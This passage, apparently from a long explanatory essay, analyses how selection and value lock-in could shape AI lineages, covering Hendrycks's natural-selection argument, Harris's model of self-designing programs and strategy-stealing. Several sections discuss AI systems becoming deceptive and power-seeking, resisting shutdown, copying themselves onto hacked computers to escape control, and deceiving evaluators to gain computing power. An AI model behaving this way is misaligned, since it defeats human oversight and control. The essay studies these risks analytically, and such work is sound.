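Mutations are random, whereas someone who redesigns an AI system usually has a reason to expect an improvement. Boudry and Friederich point out that engineers partly understand what they are changing. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI systems could also inherit acquired traits, as individuals do in Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian model.

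If a smaller share of changes is harmful, a lineage can survive more of them. So the best rate of change is probably much higher for self-modifying agents than for bacteria, as the critics expect.

When agents choose their own modifications, their final values are less likely to change. An agent of the kind Omohundro describes would normally refuse a change to its final goals, even one that would help it grow faster, whereas a bacterium can't refuse a mutation. A lineage with new final values would then have to come from a mistake or from an agent that wanted its values to change.

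This suggests that selection among values that some lineage already holds could work as fast as growth rates allow, without any lineage having to change its values. But selection for values that nobody holds yet might not begin for a long time. The delay depends on how often self-modification goes wrong, and there is still little evidence on that.

Animals and plants inherit their genes mainly from their parents, although bacteria often swap genes. Values and inventions spread much more freely. Boudry and Friederich say that when AI developers copy one another's improvements, lines of descent become so tangled that natural selection "loses traction". If every company adopts a rival's discovery within a month, the company that made it has little time to outgrow the others.

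Values can also spread without descendants. A celibate monastic order can last for centuries by recruiting all its members from outside. In Price's equation, the transmission term accounts for all of its success. Enough converts can sustain a value that slows its holders' growth, while a value that speeds growth can still fail if too many of its holders' successors abandon it. Predictions from growth rates alone are therefore most reliable when nobody can be persuaded to change their values, as would be the case if every lineage had locked in its final values.

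### Whether anyone controls the selection

The evolutionary argument about AI best known among safety researchers comes from a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks expected companies and governments to adopt the most effective systems to beat their rivals, and he expected those systems to be deceptive and power-seeking, with only weak moral constraints. If he is right, competition will shape the values of AI systems whatever most of their designers want.

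Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet these conditions, but point out that dogs do too, and selection has made most breeds meeker because people kill a dog that attacks them or stop it from breeding. In their view, Hendrycks starts from a minimal definition of natural selection that covers dog breeding, then draws a conclusion that follows only when selection is blind. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and that AI systems are still domesticated because companies currently decide which ones to develop and release.

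Competition between companies doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, largely because passengers won't use an airline they think is dangerous. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich expect customers, regulators and courts to put similar pressure on AI companies.

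They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has many more uses and even its makers don't understand how it works. But breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes. They sometimes got a poisonous potato, but they could still steer a breed roughly where they wanted. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because people have also bred dogs to fight. Breeders also start with existing plants and animals, whose traits can persist. Boudry (2025), in an essay with the same title as the paper, observes that dogs still sometimes bite and cattle still struggle against slaughter after thousands of years of breeding.

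The scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone in charge. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomed this distinction but thought the ecosystem scenario was further off than they suggested. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argued that even breeding could fail in another way. Breeders of complex AI systems have to judge them by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss a rare, catastrophic failure.

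The token market is a small example of a breeder getting something it didn't want. Pilgrim and colleagues decided exactly which agents could reproduce and on what terms, but they charged for one thing and ended up with agents that got nine sums in ten wrong. Boudry and Friederich could fairly answer that these agents weren't selfish and that any customer who checked the sums would have gone elsewhere. A breeder's control therefore depends on how well it checks the results, and an AI system's final values are much harder to check than its arithmetic.

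An AI system might also hide traits that its breeders want to remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that only a system that is already selfish has a reason to hide its selfishness, so hiding can't explain how selfishness evolves. For natural selection to produce selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish and deceptive than the last without the designers ever reacting effectively. Müller and colleagues think the origin of the deception matters less, because even deception that came from training could help a system get out of human control and copy itself, and evolution could begin from there. They cite reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit instructions and by breaking into other computers, but accept that evolution did not produce this behaviour.

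Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if highly capable AI systems reproduced without supervision and competed for resources over many generations, they could well come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich disagree with him about how likely people are to lose control of AI reproduction, and how soon.

Domestication is a less comforting comparison for values in the very long run, because it requires a breeder outside the population. People can breed dogs because they have power over them, but nobody could breed competitors that were themselves the most powerful actors in the world. Boudry and Friederich expect that advanced AI systems would direct their own evolution, with far more foresight than humans have ever had, and would hardly submit to a "bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution".

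That is plausible for each lineage taken separately. But a lineage's control over its own descendants doesn't give it control over how fast other lineages grow. Even if all the holders of A and B in the first example were excellent planners who designed every successor perfectly, B would still end up with 94% of the population. The holders of A would foresee this, though, and could try to grow faster themselves or reach an agreement with the holders of B while A was still in the majority.

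## Fixing values as a one-way step in a growing population

In MacAskill's account, all lineages begin changeable and some later lock their values, whereas those in the last section were either locked or changeable from the start. Locked lineages can't become changeable again, so a small but steady rate of locking can fill a population with them, even if locking gives them no advantage.

Suppose every lineage grows at the same rate, and in each period 1% of the changeable population locks its values permanently. After 100 periods, about 63% of the population is locked (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). After 500 periods, more than 99% is locked, even though no lineage has outgrown any other.

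### How much faster changeable lineages must grow

The LessWrong critic expects changeable lineages to grow faster. Suppose the locked population multiplies by *w* in each period and the changeable population by *v*, and a share *r* of the changeable population then locks. The part that stays changeable has multiplied by *v*(1 − *r*), so changeable lineages keep a lasting share only if

*v*(1 − *r*) > *w*.

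If they do, the locked share of the whole population settles at

*vr*/(*v* − *w*).

When *w* is 1 and *r* is 1%, changeable lineages need a growth advantage of slightly more than 1%. The table starts with an entirely changeable population.

| Growth advantage of changeable lineages | Locked after 100 periods | Locked in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 57% | 100% |
| 2% | 39% | 51% |
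| 3% | 31% | 34% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

If changeable lineages have a 0.5% growth advantage over locked ones, their share of the population still falls toward zero, because 1% of their members lock in each period and faster growth makes up only half of that loss. With a 3% advantage, they keep about two-thirds of the population indefinitely. The locked share then stays near 34% only because newly locked members keep joining it. The share of a lineage that locked long ago halves about every 36 periods. So the critic can be right that each locked lineage loses share, even while locked lineages as a group hold a third of the population.

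Something similar happens in plants. Many flowering plants reject their own pollen, and biologists often regard the loss of this ability as irreversible. According to *How rapidly do self‐compatible populations evolve selfing?*, in at least four plant families, lineages that have lost it die out more often and diversify more slowly than close relatives that still have it. Yet the shift to self-fertilisation is one of the most common evolutionary trends in flowering plants.

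Biologists have called self-fertilisation an "evolutionary dead end". *Multiple independent origins of auto-pollination in tropical orchids (Bulbophyllum)* notes that this phrase combines two claims, that the plants can't go back and that their lineages die out faster than they split into new species. The Madagascan orchids in that study supported the first claim but gave only weak evidence for faster extinction. The argument about locked values also needs to separate these claims, because rivals won't necessarily outgrow a lineage that can't reopen its values.

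### Chance, failed locks and absolute numbers

The condition for changeable lineages to persist has the same form as the error threshold in the last section, except that locking replaces copying errors. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) use nearly the same model for two genotypes, where the fitter can mutate into the less fit but not the reverse. They warn that the threshold is strict only in an infinitely large population. In a finite one, chance will eventually eliminate the fitter type, because nothing can recreate it.

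This matters if a few large actors decide for all their members at once. Suppose there are five great powers, each with a 1% chance per period of locking in its values, and none ever splits. The chance that all five have locked in their values within 500 periods is about 97%. Faster growth doesn't protect the changeable powers, because when a power locks in, no part of it stays changeable.

Bull and colleagues also consider mutations back to the fitter type. Even rare ones keep that type from disappearing completely. In the table's second row, changeable lineages had a 0.5% advantage and still died out. If one in a thousand locked members became changeable again in each period, perhaps because the lock was faulty, changeable lineages would instead keep about 15% of the population.

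A group's share of a population can also shrink while its numbers grow. *Criticality in the Luria-Delbrück model with an arbitrary mutation rate* (2024) examines dividing cells that mutate irreversibly with probability *p* in each cycle. Each cell divides in two, so the expected number of unmutated cells is multiplied by 2(1 − *p*) per cycle. If *p* is below one half, unmutated cells have some chance of lasting for ever. When *p* is 10% and both types divide equally fast, only about 0.5% of cells are still unmutated after 50 generations, but the expected number of unmutated descendants from a single founder is nearly six trillion. Changeable lineages could likewise grow in number while becoming a smaller share of a rapidly expanding civilisation. As with the religious community that shrank to a thousandth of humanity, whether they had lost would depend on whether they wanted to survive or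 to shape most of what happens.

### A tree of programs

In these calculations, growth rates are constant. But the critics back changeable lineages because they can improve, and if they do, a lineage that locks late locks in a better design than one that locks early. Harris's model of self-designing AI systems allows for this. It covers whole programs, so a locked lineage in the model has fixed its entire design as well as its final values.

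Each program is a point on Harris's tree, with a branch to each successor it might design and a probability for each branch. Fitness is the computing power that people give to a program's descendants. A lineage never moves back up the tree, because there are so many possible programs that redesign would almost never lead back to an earlier one. Even an exact copy counts as a new point, one generation further down.

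Fitness can fall in this model even when selection has alternatives. If every program designed two successors, one 90% as fit as itself and one 80% as fit, selection would favour the fitter successor each time. But after 50 generations, even the best program would have only about 0.5% of the original fitness. Harris finds this counter-intuitive, since it is hard to see why an AI system would make successors less capable than itself. He adds, however, that a temporary drop in fitness could be necessary for long-term success.

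A program's present fitness is therefore a poor predictor of its line's long-run growth. Harris uses what he calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which the program's descendants multiply in each generation over the long run. If one unit of the program has *Z* units of descendants after *s* generations, the exponent is the value that the *s*-th root of *Z* approaches as *s* grows. For example, a line whose fitness alternates between 3 and 1 has an average fitness of 2, but its exponent is √3, or about 1.73. A line with a steady fitness of 1.8 has a higher exponent, and if both lines start at the same size, it will be about 47 times larger after 100 generations.

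The exponent can't rise from a program to its descendants, because the program's own total already includes its best branch. But it can fall, and early steps can have permanent effects. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and each program is equally likely to design a slightly fitter or slightly less fit successor. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. Programs that rise at every step approach a fitness of 2. Although no program in this example locks anything, a program that falls at the first step can have descendants that approach 1 but never exceed it, so its line's share of the population dwindles to nothing.

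Wang and colleagues measured how well a self-rewriting coding agent's own test score predicts how good its later descendants will be. On two sets of programming problems, predictions based on that score had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with the outcome. Their own method, which pools the test results of the agent and all its descendants so far, had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. Like Harris's exponent, it rates a program by what comes after it, but Wang and colleagues were looking for the best final agent rather than the fastest-growing line.

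### Keeping good designs

Programs can design successors less fit than themselves, so Harris asks what would stop fitness from falling. His weaker condition, η-preservation, requires every program to have at least a fixed probability, η, of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. A program could satisfy this by sometimes proposing itself as the successor.

Developers already use a related safeguard. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of its coding agents and picks the next agent to modify from it, so one bad rewrite doesn't destroy the design it started from. An agent enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code. Archived agents aren't locked, though, because the system can pick them again and change them.

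Under η-preservation, a population's long-run growth factor is at least η times the highest fitness that its programs can reach. This guarantee is weak if η is small, and it doesn't make fitness converge. Harris gives an example in which a main line of programs always has a fitness of 1 but keeps producing less fit offshoots, with a fitness of zero in one generation and an intermediate value in the next. If half of the successors go to offshoots and the intermediate value is 0.5, the population's average fitness ends up oscillating between 0.4 and 0.625 forever.

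His stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to produce a locked copy of itself with probability at least η. The locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only makes copies of itself. Every design that appears therefore leaves behind a stock of locked copies that can't get better or worse.

### What happens when there is a ceiling

Harris proves that if there is an upper limit on the fitness programs can reach, then under η-locking the locked programs' share of the population tends to 100%.

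The proof is easier to follow with numbers. Let the limit be 2 and let η be 10%. Choose a threshold a little below the limit, such as 1.9, and call the locked programs with a fitness above it the elite. The other programs are of three kinds:

- Locked programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9 in each generation.
- Unlocked programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less also multiply by at most 1.9.
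- Unlocked programs with a fitness above 1.9 may multiply by almost 2, but at least 10% of their successors are locked copies that join the elite. At most 2 × 0.9, or 1.8, remain outside it.

So the population outside the elite can't multiply by more than 1.9. The elite never loses a member to the rest. At least one line within it multiplies by more than 1.9, because unlocked programs eventually exceed that fitness and leave locked copies. The elite must therefore grow to almost the whole population, however small it is at first. The same argument works for a threshold of 1.99 or 1.999, so in the end nearly every program is locked and close to the maximum fitness.

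As in the simple model, unlocked programs can outgrow locked ones only if their fitness advantage makes up for what they lose to locking, and near a fitness ceiling that advantage is too small. A program that locks far below the ceiling shrinks relative to fitter rivals. If it locks at a fitness of 1.5 and a rival has a fitness of 2, its size relative to the rival falls by 25% each generation.

This theorem gives MacAskill's view some support, since locked programs prevail in open competition. But it is about locked programs as a group, and in one of Harris's examples the group takes over while the share of each locked lineage tends to zero. In that example, a main line of programs has fitness 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. In each generation, a fraction η of successors lock and the rest continue the line, so every locked lineage is eventually overtaken by slightly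 fitter ones that locked later. If η is 1%, the largest locked lineages at generation 10,000 are those that locked at about generation 950. At generation 1,000,000, they are those that locked at about generation 10,000.

If some program reaches the maximum, its locked copies keep a share of the population for ever, because no rival can grow faster than they do. For any particular set of values to last in this way, some program must reach the limit and lock them in there; the existence of a limit is not enough. The most obvious real-world candidate for this limit is technological maturity.

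### What happens without a ceiling

If fitness can rise without limit, new unlocked programs can keep displacing the locked ones. Harris describes another main line of programs, each far fitter than the last. In every generation, a fraction η of successors become locked copies, a smaller or similar fraction continue the line, and the rest have zero fitness.

Suppose that in each generation 10% of programs lock their values, 10% continue the line, and each program on the line is a thousand times fitter than its predecessor. Then at any time about 80% of the population has zero fitness and about 10% is locked, nearly all of it from the latest step. A lineage that has just locked makes up about 10% of the population, but its share falls to about 0.1% after one generation and about one part in a hundred million after two. The critic's prediction holds in an extreme form, because every lineage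 that locks loses almost immediately to one that kept changing.

Most members of this population also leave no descendants, even though average fitness rises without limit. Harris proves that under η-locking without a ceiling, average fitness must keep reaching new highs, but he doesn't know whether it could keep falling back to low levels in between.

Unlocked programs keep a lasting share of the population only if improvement is fast as well as endless. Suppose the *n*-th program on the main line has a fitness of *n*, and in each generation 1% of successors lock while the rest continue the line. Fitness has no upper limit, but each step is a smaller percentage gain than the last. Locked programs make up about a third of the population at generation 1,000, 78% at generation 10,000 and 99.9% at generation 100,000. The locked programs most common at generation 100,000 locked about 1,000 generations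 earlier. As a group, locked programs again take over the population, although each one is eventually replaced.

*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* recounts how Wiser and colleagues measured the fitness of Lenski's *E. coli* over 50,000 generations and compared how well two curves fitted the data. One levels off at a maximum, and the other, a power law, slows down but never stops rising. Both fitted well, but the power law fitted much better. Measurements over a limited time can't rule out a later ceiling, and engineers may not improve AI systems the way bacteria adapt to a flask. But if AI systems did improve along a power law, each gain would be a smaller percentage than the last, as in the earlier example, and locked programs would eventually be in the majority even without a ceiling.

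### Early and late lock-in

The dispute between MacAskill and the critics therefore depends partly on timing. Suppose designs improve steadily for 100 periods, so that growth per period rises from 0% to 5%, and then stop improving. Four lineages start at the same size and lock at different times. The table gives their sizes relative to the lineage that waits until improvement ends.

| Locks at period | Growth per period after locking | Relative size at period 100 | Relative size at period 1,000 |
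|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% | about 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 50 | 2.5% | 55% | about 1 in 5 billion |
| 90 | 4.5% | 98% | about 1 in 75 |
| 100 | 5% | 100% | 100% |

The lineage that locks at period 90 seems to lose almost nothing, but its small disadvantage never goes away. Lineages that lock early need to stop the competition before the gap widens. If they do so by period 100, the lineage that locked halfway through is still more than half the leader's size, and even the one that locked at the start is not negligible.

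In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up enormously, starts within ten years at more than one in three. If explosive technological progress and industrial growth follow, he thinks many new ways to make values persist will come in quick succession. A short interval between the first chance to lock values and the end of improvement would help those who lock their values early, since rivals would have less time to outgrow them. But the interval has to be short compared with the time lineages take to grow and redesign themselves. If AI systems can design successors every week, ten years is more than 500 generations.

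Waiting to lock risks losing the values someone wants to prevail. A lineage that stays changeable for 100 periods, with a 99.9% chance of keeping its values in each, has about a 90% chance of still holding them when it locks. At 99% per period, the chance is 37%, so the lineage would probably lock in a very competitive design that served something other than what its founders wanted. The case for locking early is therefore stronger when values are less likely to survive each period, and weaker when designs improve quickly.

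Harris's theorem also does not determine what the winning programs would be like apart from their fitness. He considers a case where people give programs computing power partly for real ability and partly because the programs deceive them. If ability can add up to 10 units of fitness, deception can add up to 3 more, and programs can improve in each independently, the highest reachable fitness is 13. A population that approaches this maximum must become both as able and as deceptive as possible, and lock-in would then preserve the deception along with the ability. Harris tentatively suggests allocating computing power by objective tests rather than human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving human evaluators, though programs might still find ways to exploit the tests.

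### How far the model applies

Harris assumes that every program's chance of locking is at least some fixed minimum, and doesn't explain why a program would lock at all. If the chance fell as programs improved, locked programs might never take over. For example, if it started at 1% and halved in each generation, and all programs grew equally fast, only about 2% of the population would ever lock. One would expect the chance to fall roughly like this if the forum commenter is right that capable people prefer exploring to staying the same.

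A locked copy in Harris's model also keeps the same fitness forever, because fitness there depends on how people choose to allocate computing power. By contrast, the locked lineages in the last section lost ground whenever a disruption made their way of life obsolete, and enough disruptions could let changeable lineages survive even under a ceiling. If AI systems came to control their own resources, their fitness would depend on what their rivals were doing, and a design that was the best available when it locked might not stay the best.

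The programs also don't interact, so they can't merge, borrow code, form coalitions or react to what a rival has become. A group of changeable companies that copied one another's discoveries might improve faster than any single branch of Harris's tree. On the other hand, a locked program in the model can't defend its territory or make credible threats, so it can't turn an early lead into security.

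The most important assumption for the argument about values is that locking freezes the whole program. A program locked at generation 100 keeps its generation-100 skills forever and loses to later programs because their skills are better. Harris's proof does not show that a lineage would lose in the same way if it fixed only its values and kept improving its skill at pursuing them.

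## Fixed values with changing methods

An actor that fixed only its final values could keep learning, unlike the locked programs in Harris's model. It could copy its rivals' best methods, gather resources as fast as they did, and use those resources for its own aims once the competition was over. If every actor could do this, final values would no longer affect how well anyone competed. Writers on the subject call this decoupling.

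Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, illustrates the separation of values from methods with parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The parents don't have to be good at fighting because the guard does the work, but their love for their children is still the reason for it. An actor could likewise keep its values while repeatedly replacing its AI workers with the most competitive ones available.

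### A race through space

Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in* with Finnveden and Riedel, made this argument in a 2012 blog post about spreading happiness to the stars. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Creating happy lives straight away would slow the Eudaimonians down, because star systems full of happy people would launch fewer new probes than they could. But Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can spread at almost full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies within anyone's reach, and only then start creating happy lives.

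In the meantime, their values require only that their probes carry extra instructions. A probe that can build copies of itself at another star needs so much machinery, fuel and data that Shulman thought the extra instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Luck, such as a shorter gap between stars in one direction, would matter far more. The instructions wouldn't have to describe a happy life, since they could make the probes obey later orders.

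The Locusts might also use enormous resources to gain a little speed, for example by taking whole solar systems apart to make rockets. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to do the same early on, when a small lead could decide who got many galaxies, and to stop once few galaxies were left to win.

His argument needs several conditions:

- Carrying the values must cost very little compared with the effects of chance.
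- The race must end. The expansion of the universe puts everything beyond some billions of light years out of reach, so a tiny handicap has limited time to matter. In an endless universe, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take almost everything.
- The probes must copy their instructions almost perfectly, which error-correcting codes could allow.
- The Eudaimonians must control a good part of the frontier at the start.
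- They must be able to hold what they have claimed until they use it, or else use it quickly.
- They must be patient for billions of years.

Shulman was responding to Hanson's work on such races. Hanson agreed that the strategy could succeed but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

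### Strategy-stealing

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the general version of the argument its usual name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from mathematics. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, because an extra move never hurts.

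Christiano assumes that for any strategy an AI system with alien goals might use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence means resources that people can later use for whatever they decide they want. Suppose such an AI system controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group uses the analogous strategy, each should expect to gain about as much influence as the AI system does. Humans would then keep about 99% of the influence.

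The humans in this example don't have to fix their values or even know what they are, because they only have to keep their resources available. So the argument also applies to people who are still deciding what they value, as long as they compete effectively in the meantime.

Christiano said he meant this as something to assume within other arguments, and much of the discussion of it concerns how it could fail. It needs at least the following:

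- People must be able to build AI systems that are as capable as their rivals' and that work for them.
- One side's gain must be the other's loss. If both can lose, copying a rival's moves may not be worth the risk.
- The actor must care mainly about the long run, and its values must not rule out the methods that work.
- People must actually use the strategy. Christiano himself worried that they would hand their resources to an AI system that seemed like a good idea at the time.

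The programmer Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that people were also using the name for a stronger claim, that equal influence would lead to a good outcome. That claim requires resources to be as useful later as they are now. Dai also doubted that an AI system that deferred to its owner's present wishes could compete with one that planned for itself, since the deferring system would inherit its owner's mistakes. Christiano replied that he was thinking less of a wish like "start a car company" than of a general instruction to acquire influence and leave the owner in control of it.

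A small game from another LessWrong discussion shows why it matters whether both sides can lose. A and B compete for control, and at most one of them can win. Each scores 3 for winning and 0 if the contest ruins them both. A scores 2 if B wins, because it thinks B's aims are fairly decent, but B scores 0 if A wins. A moves first and can try to seize control, wait or give up. Trying to seize control gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If A waits, B gets the same three options, and if B waits too, each has a 50% chance of winning.

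B would force the issue, because its expected payoff is then 1.8 (60% of 3) rather than 1.5 (50% of 3). A can expect 1.8 if it forces the issue, 1.2 if it waits and 2 if it gives up, so it gives up. If A had cared as little about B's aims as B does about A's, it would have forced the issue and won 60% of the time. A has the same options as B, but its values make the aggressive ones less attractive. Because A partly shares B's aims, it still gets two-thirds of what it could have hoped for when it gives up.

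### Values that are costly to hold

A value can also put an actor at a disadvantage because of what it requires. Carlsmith's examples include actors who refuse to lie or to use certain weapons, who want to protect biological humans, whose frailty a rival can exploit, or who object to suffering that the most efficient methods would cause. These actors can't avoid the disadvantage by keeping their values and changing their methods, because the values themselves limit which methods they can use. A negotiator who values honesty for its own sake, for example, can't take up lying or drop it as needed, the way one who wants only peace can.

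How much a value puts an actor at a disadvantage depends on the circumstances. An actor that refuses to build a terrible weapon loses nothing if nobody ever fights, but may lose everything in a war that the weapon would have decided. Wanting to enjoy resources now is a steadier disadvantage. If two actors start with equal resources that grow at the same rate, and one consumes 5% of its own in every generation while the other consumes nothing, the first will have about 8% as much as the second after 50 generations (0.95⁵⁰).

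The actor could avoid this by permanently dividing its resources. If it sets aside half for present pleasures and invests the other half as patiently as its rival, its investments will always be half as large as they could have been, but they will never fall further behind. Christiano similarly suggests treating the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term as a separate, smaller actor, so that more patient rivals get only a one-time advantage. Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value, if people would have cared more about the long term after thinking about it properly. The division also works only if the impatient part never takes more than its share.

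The Locusts raise a different problem, because they value growth itself and have nothing to save for. In a toy model from the LessWrong discussion, two actors each own half of a galaxy and can burn any part of their share to compete for a second galaxy. They divide the new galaxy in proportion to what each has burned. If both want to own as much as possible, each burns half of its share and ends up with a quarter of the old galaxy and half of the new one. Both would be better off if they agreed to burn nothing.

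Suppose one of them is a Locust that cares only about its share of the new galaxy, so it burns everything it has. The other actor does best by burning about 41% of its own holdings, which gets it 29% of the new galaxy. Burning everything would get it half of the new galaxy but leave it with less in total. An agreement could still prevent the waste, though this Locust would demand at least 71% of the new galaxy. Carlsmith argues that no agreement would help against an actor that wants to burn resources for its own sake.

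How much the extra burning achieves depends partly on physics. Accelerating a probe from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light multiplies its kinetic energy by about 3.5 but makes it less than 1% faster, so a Locust soon gains very little speed by burning more fuel. But one participant in the discussion pointed out that a Locust could send more probes instead.

Locusts may also never exist. Carlsmith concedes that he can pick the rival from all possible sets of values, and that it would be surprising if none had an advantage over ours. Real competition will involve far fewer sets of values, though he does think it would favour actors that come to value power or growth for its own sake. Assadi describes how this could happen in space, where agents that want resources only to reproduce might gradually outcompete those that also want them for other things. Even if someone later stopped the competition,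 it would already have shaped the values of the people or machines who then chose the future. Saving resources for later therefore helps an actor only if whoever spends them still shares the actor's original values.

### Loyal successors take time

The essay *Will Values and Competition Decouple?* accepts that patient actors can postpone their aims, but objects that this assumes they can ensure their successors' loyalty without giving anything up. An actor content with any successor doesn't have to check what the successor wants, so it can try out a radical new design while a more careful rival is still testing one. If this recklessness makes it faster, values still affect competition.

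An actor faces the same tradeoff whenever its values might change. Some people give to charity while young because they fear they will later lose the desire to give. Some devout people avoid learning things that could disturb their faith. Both protect their values but give up money or knowledge that could have made them more influential. An actor that can copy itself may hesitate to send copies far away, since they might turn against it. Many colonies broke with their founders, but some became very powerful, and in the essay their influence counts partly as a success for the countries that took the risk.

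A small delay in each generation can add up to a large gap in resources. For example, two actors might start with equal resources and double them every generation. The careful actor ensures that every successor keeps its values, which makes its generations take 10% longer. When the careless actor has completed 50 generations, the careful one has completed about 45.5, so the careless lineage has about 23 times the resources (2⁴·⁵⁵).

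If each generation of the careless lineage has a 95% probability of keeping its values, only 7.7% of the lineage's resources still serve the founder's values, which amounts to about 1.8 times the careful actor's resources. At 90%, the share falls to 0.5%, or about 0.12 times the careful actor's resources. The two amounts are equal when the probability is about 93.9%.

If the careful actor cares only about how many resources its own values end up with, it shouldn't insist on perfect loyalty when accepting slightly less loyalty would be much faster. Suppose lighter checks make each generation only 3% longer and preserve values 99% of the time. When the careless actor completes its fiftieth generation, the three approaches compare as follows, with the fully careful actor's holdings set at 1.

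| Checks | Extra time per generation | Chance of keeping values per generation | Size of lineage | Resources still serving the original values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90% | 23 | 0.12 |
| Light | 3% | 99% | 8.5 | 5.2 |
| Full | 10% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The lineage with no checks grows largest, but the lineage with light checks does most for its original values. This resembles what the essay calls the optimal level of value stability for agents whose actions increase the number and influence of beings similar to themselves. Insisting on exact similarity slows such an agent down, while insisting on none leaves it with fewer similar descendants, so the best level can be lower than the highest possible. If it is, successors will keep differing slightly from their makers, which will give selection new values to act on.

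### Whether the cost lasts

One commenter on the essay thought that checking would soon take almost no effort, because an AI system that has worked out how to give a successor its own goals can reuse that knowledge for every later one. Civilisations that take stars apart for energy would have the resources to check everything ten times, and they would have good reason to, since a disloyal successor might attack them. The essayist replied that new kinds of minds might keep raising new problems. An AI system may know how to align a mind of human ability, but its next successor will be far more capable and possibly built on different principles.

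In the example with two actors, this disagreement matters more than the size of the delay. If the 10% delay applies only to the first five generations, the careful actor falls half a generation behind and stays there, so the careless lineage is about 1.4 times as large after both 50 and 500 generations. If the delay never ends, the careless lineage is 23 times as large after 50 generations and about 545 times as large after 100.

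The essay also argued that even a temporary difficulty with checking might be enough to shape the future. AI systems that think quickly could go through a great deal of history in the years before checking became easy, and selection would act on their values throughout. The commenter expected only a handful of redesigns in that time, and so very little selection. Nobody knows how many redesigns there will be. If improvement depends on slow experiments or new factories, the number could be small even if the AI systems think very fast.

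The essay supports its claim that strict control of values has drawbacks by noting that today's most powerful societies aren't those that try hardest to impose their values on their members. This is weak evidence, because a government that censors its citizens also keeps useful knowledge from them, while a company can check the goals of its AI systems without doing that.

### Unclaimed resources and unfamiliar designs

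The essay also conjectures, in an appendix its author calls pure speculation, that less stability is an advantage near a "boundary", a place where agents can get at resources that nobody has claimed or used well. A boundary may be physical, like an empty region of space, or conceptual, like a new type of computer processor.

The careless lineage's advantage depends partly on how fast resources grow, because a delay misses more growth when growth is faster. If resources grew by 10% per generation instead of doubling, the same 10% delay would leave the careless lineage only about 1.5 times larger than the careful one after 50 generations. In a region where others have already claimed everything, the average lineage can't grow at all, and a careful actor that replaces each member a little more slowly needn't lose anything.

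Unfamiliar designs also matter because they make loyalty harder to check. If lineages doubled their resources every generation, and checking a wholly new type of mind made each generation take 50% longer rather than 10%, a lineage that skipped the checks would be about 100,000 times larger than one that did them after 50 of its own generations.

The two effects don't always occur together. A mature civilisation that spreads into empty space has plenty of unclaimed resources, but it may use the same well-tested probe everywhere. Shulman describes this situation, which explains how he can put the loss from loyalty at a trillionth. Growth in space is also limited by distance, because probes can't travel fast enough for a civilisation to keep doubling its territory every generation. A civilisation that spread 10% more slowly would still claim about 73% as much space (0.9³) if no one blocked it.

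Shulman's argument is therefore strongest after technology has matured, and the essay's is strongest before that, when AI systems are still inventing new kinds of successors. Someone could accept both arguments, but the careful actors might have very little left by the time technology matured, or might already have become less careful.

### Winning lineages and winning values

In the example where the careless lineage keeps its values 90% of the time, it holds 96% of all resources after 50 generations. But only about 0.5% of all resources serve the values it started with, compared with about 4% for the careful actor's values. The remaining 95% or so serve values that neither founder held.

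As a forecast, the LessWrong critic's objection requires only that fixed values end up with little influence, and theirs is 4% and falling. Whether the winners still want what their founders wanted doesn't affect the forecast. But as advice to someone deciding whether to fix her values, the objection holds only if those values would do better left open. They do at 95% per generation but not at 90%. So the critic could be right that careful actors will lose but wrong to suggest that they should have been careless.

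The outcome also depends on what the changed values become. If they turn into thousands of different sets of values, 4% may be one of the largest shares that any single set holds. But if most of them shift towards growth for its own sake, that one new value may control nearly everything.

According to the essay, competition probably won't lead to the same result wherever it starts. Future agents will mostly have to adapt to other agents, so several quite different arrangements could each be stable. Living things have competed for hundreds of millions of years and still carry traits that happened to suit their distant ancestors. People today might therefore influence the far future without fixing any value exactly, which would be what MacAskill calls persistent path-dependence.

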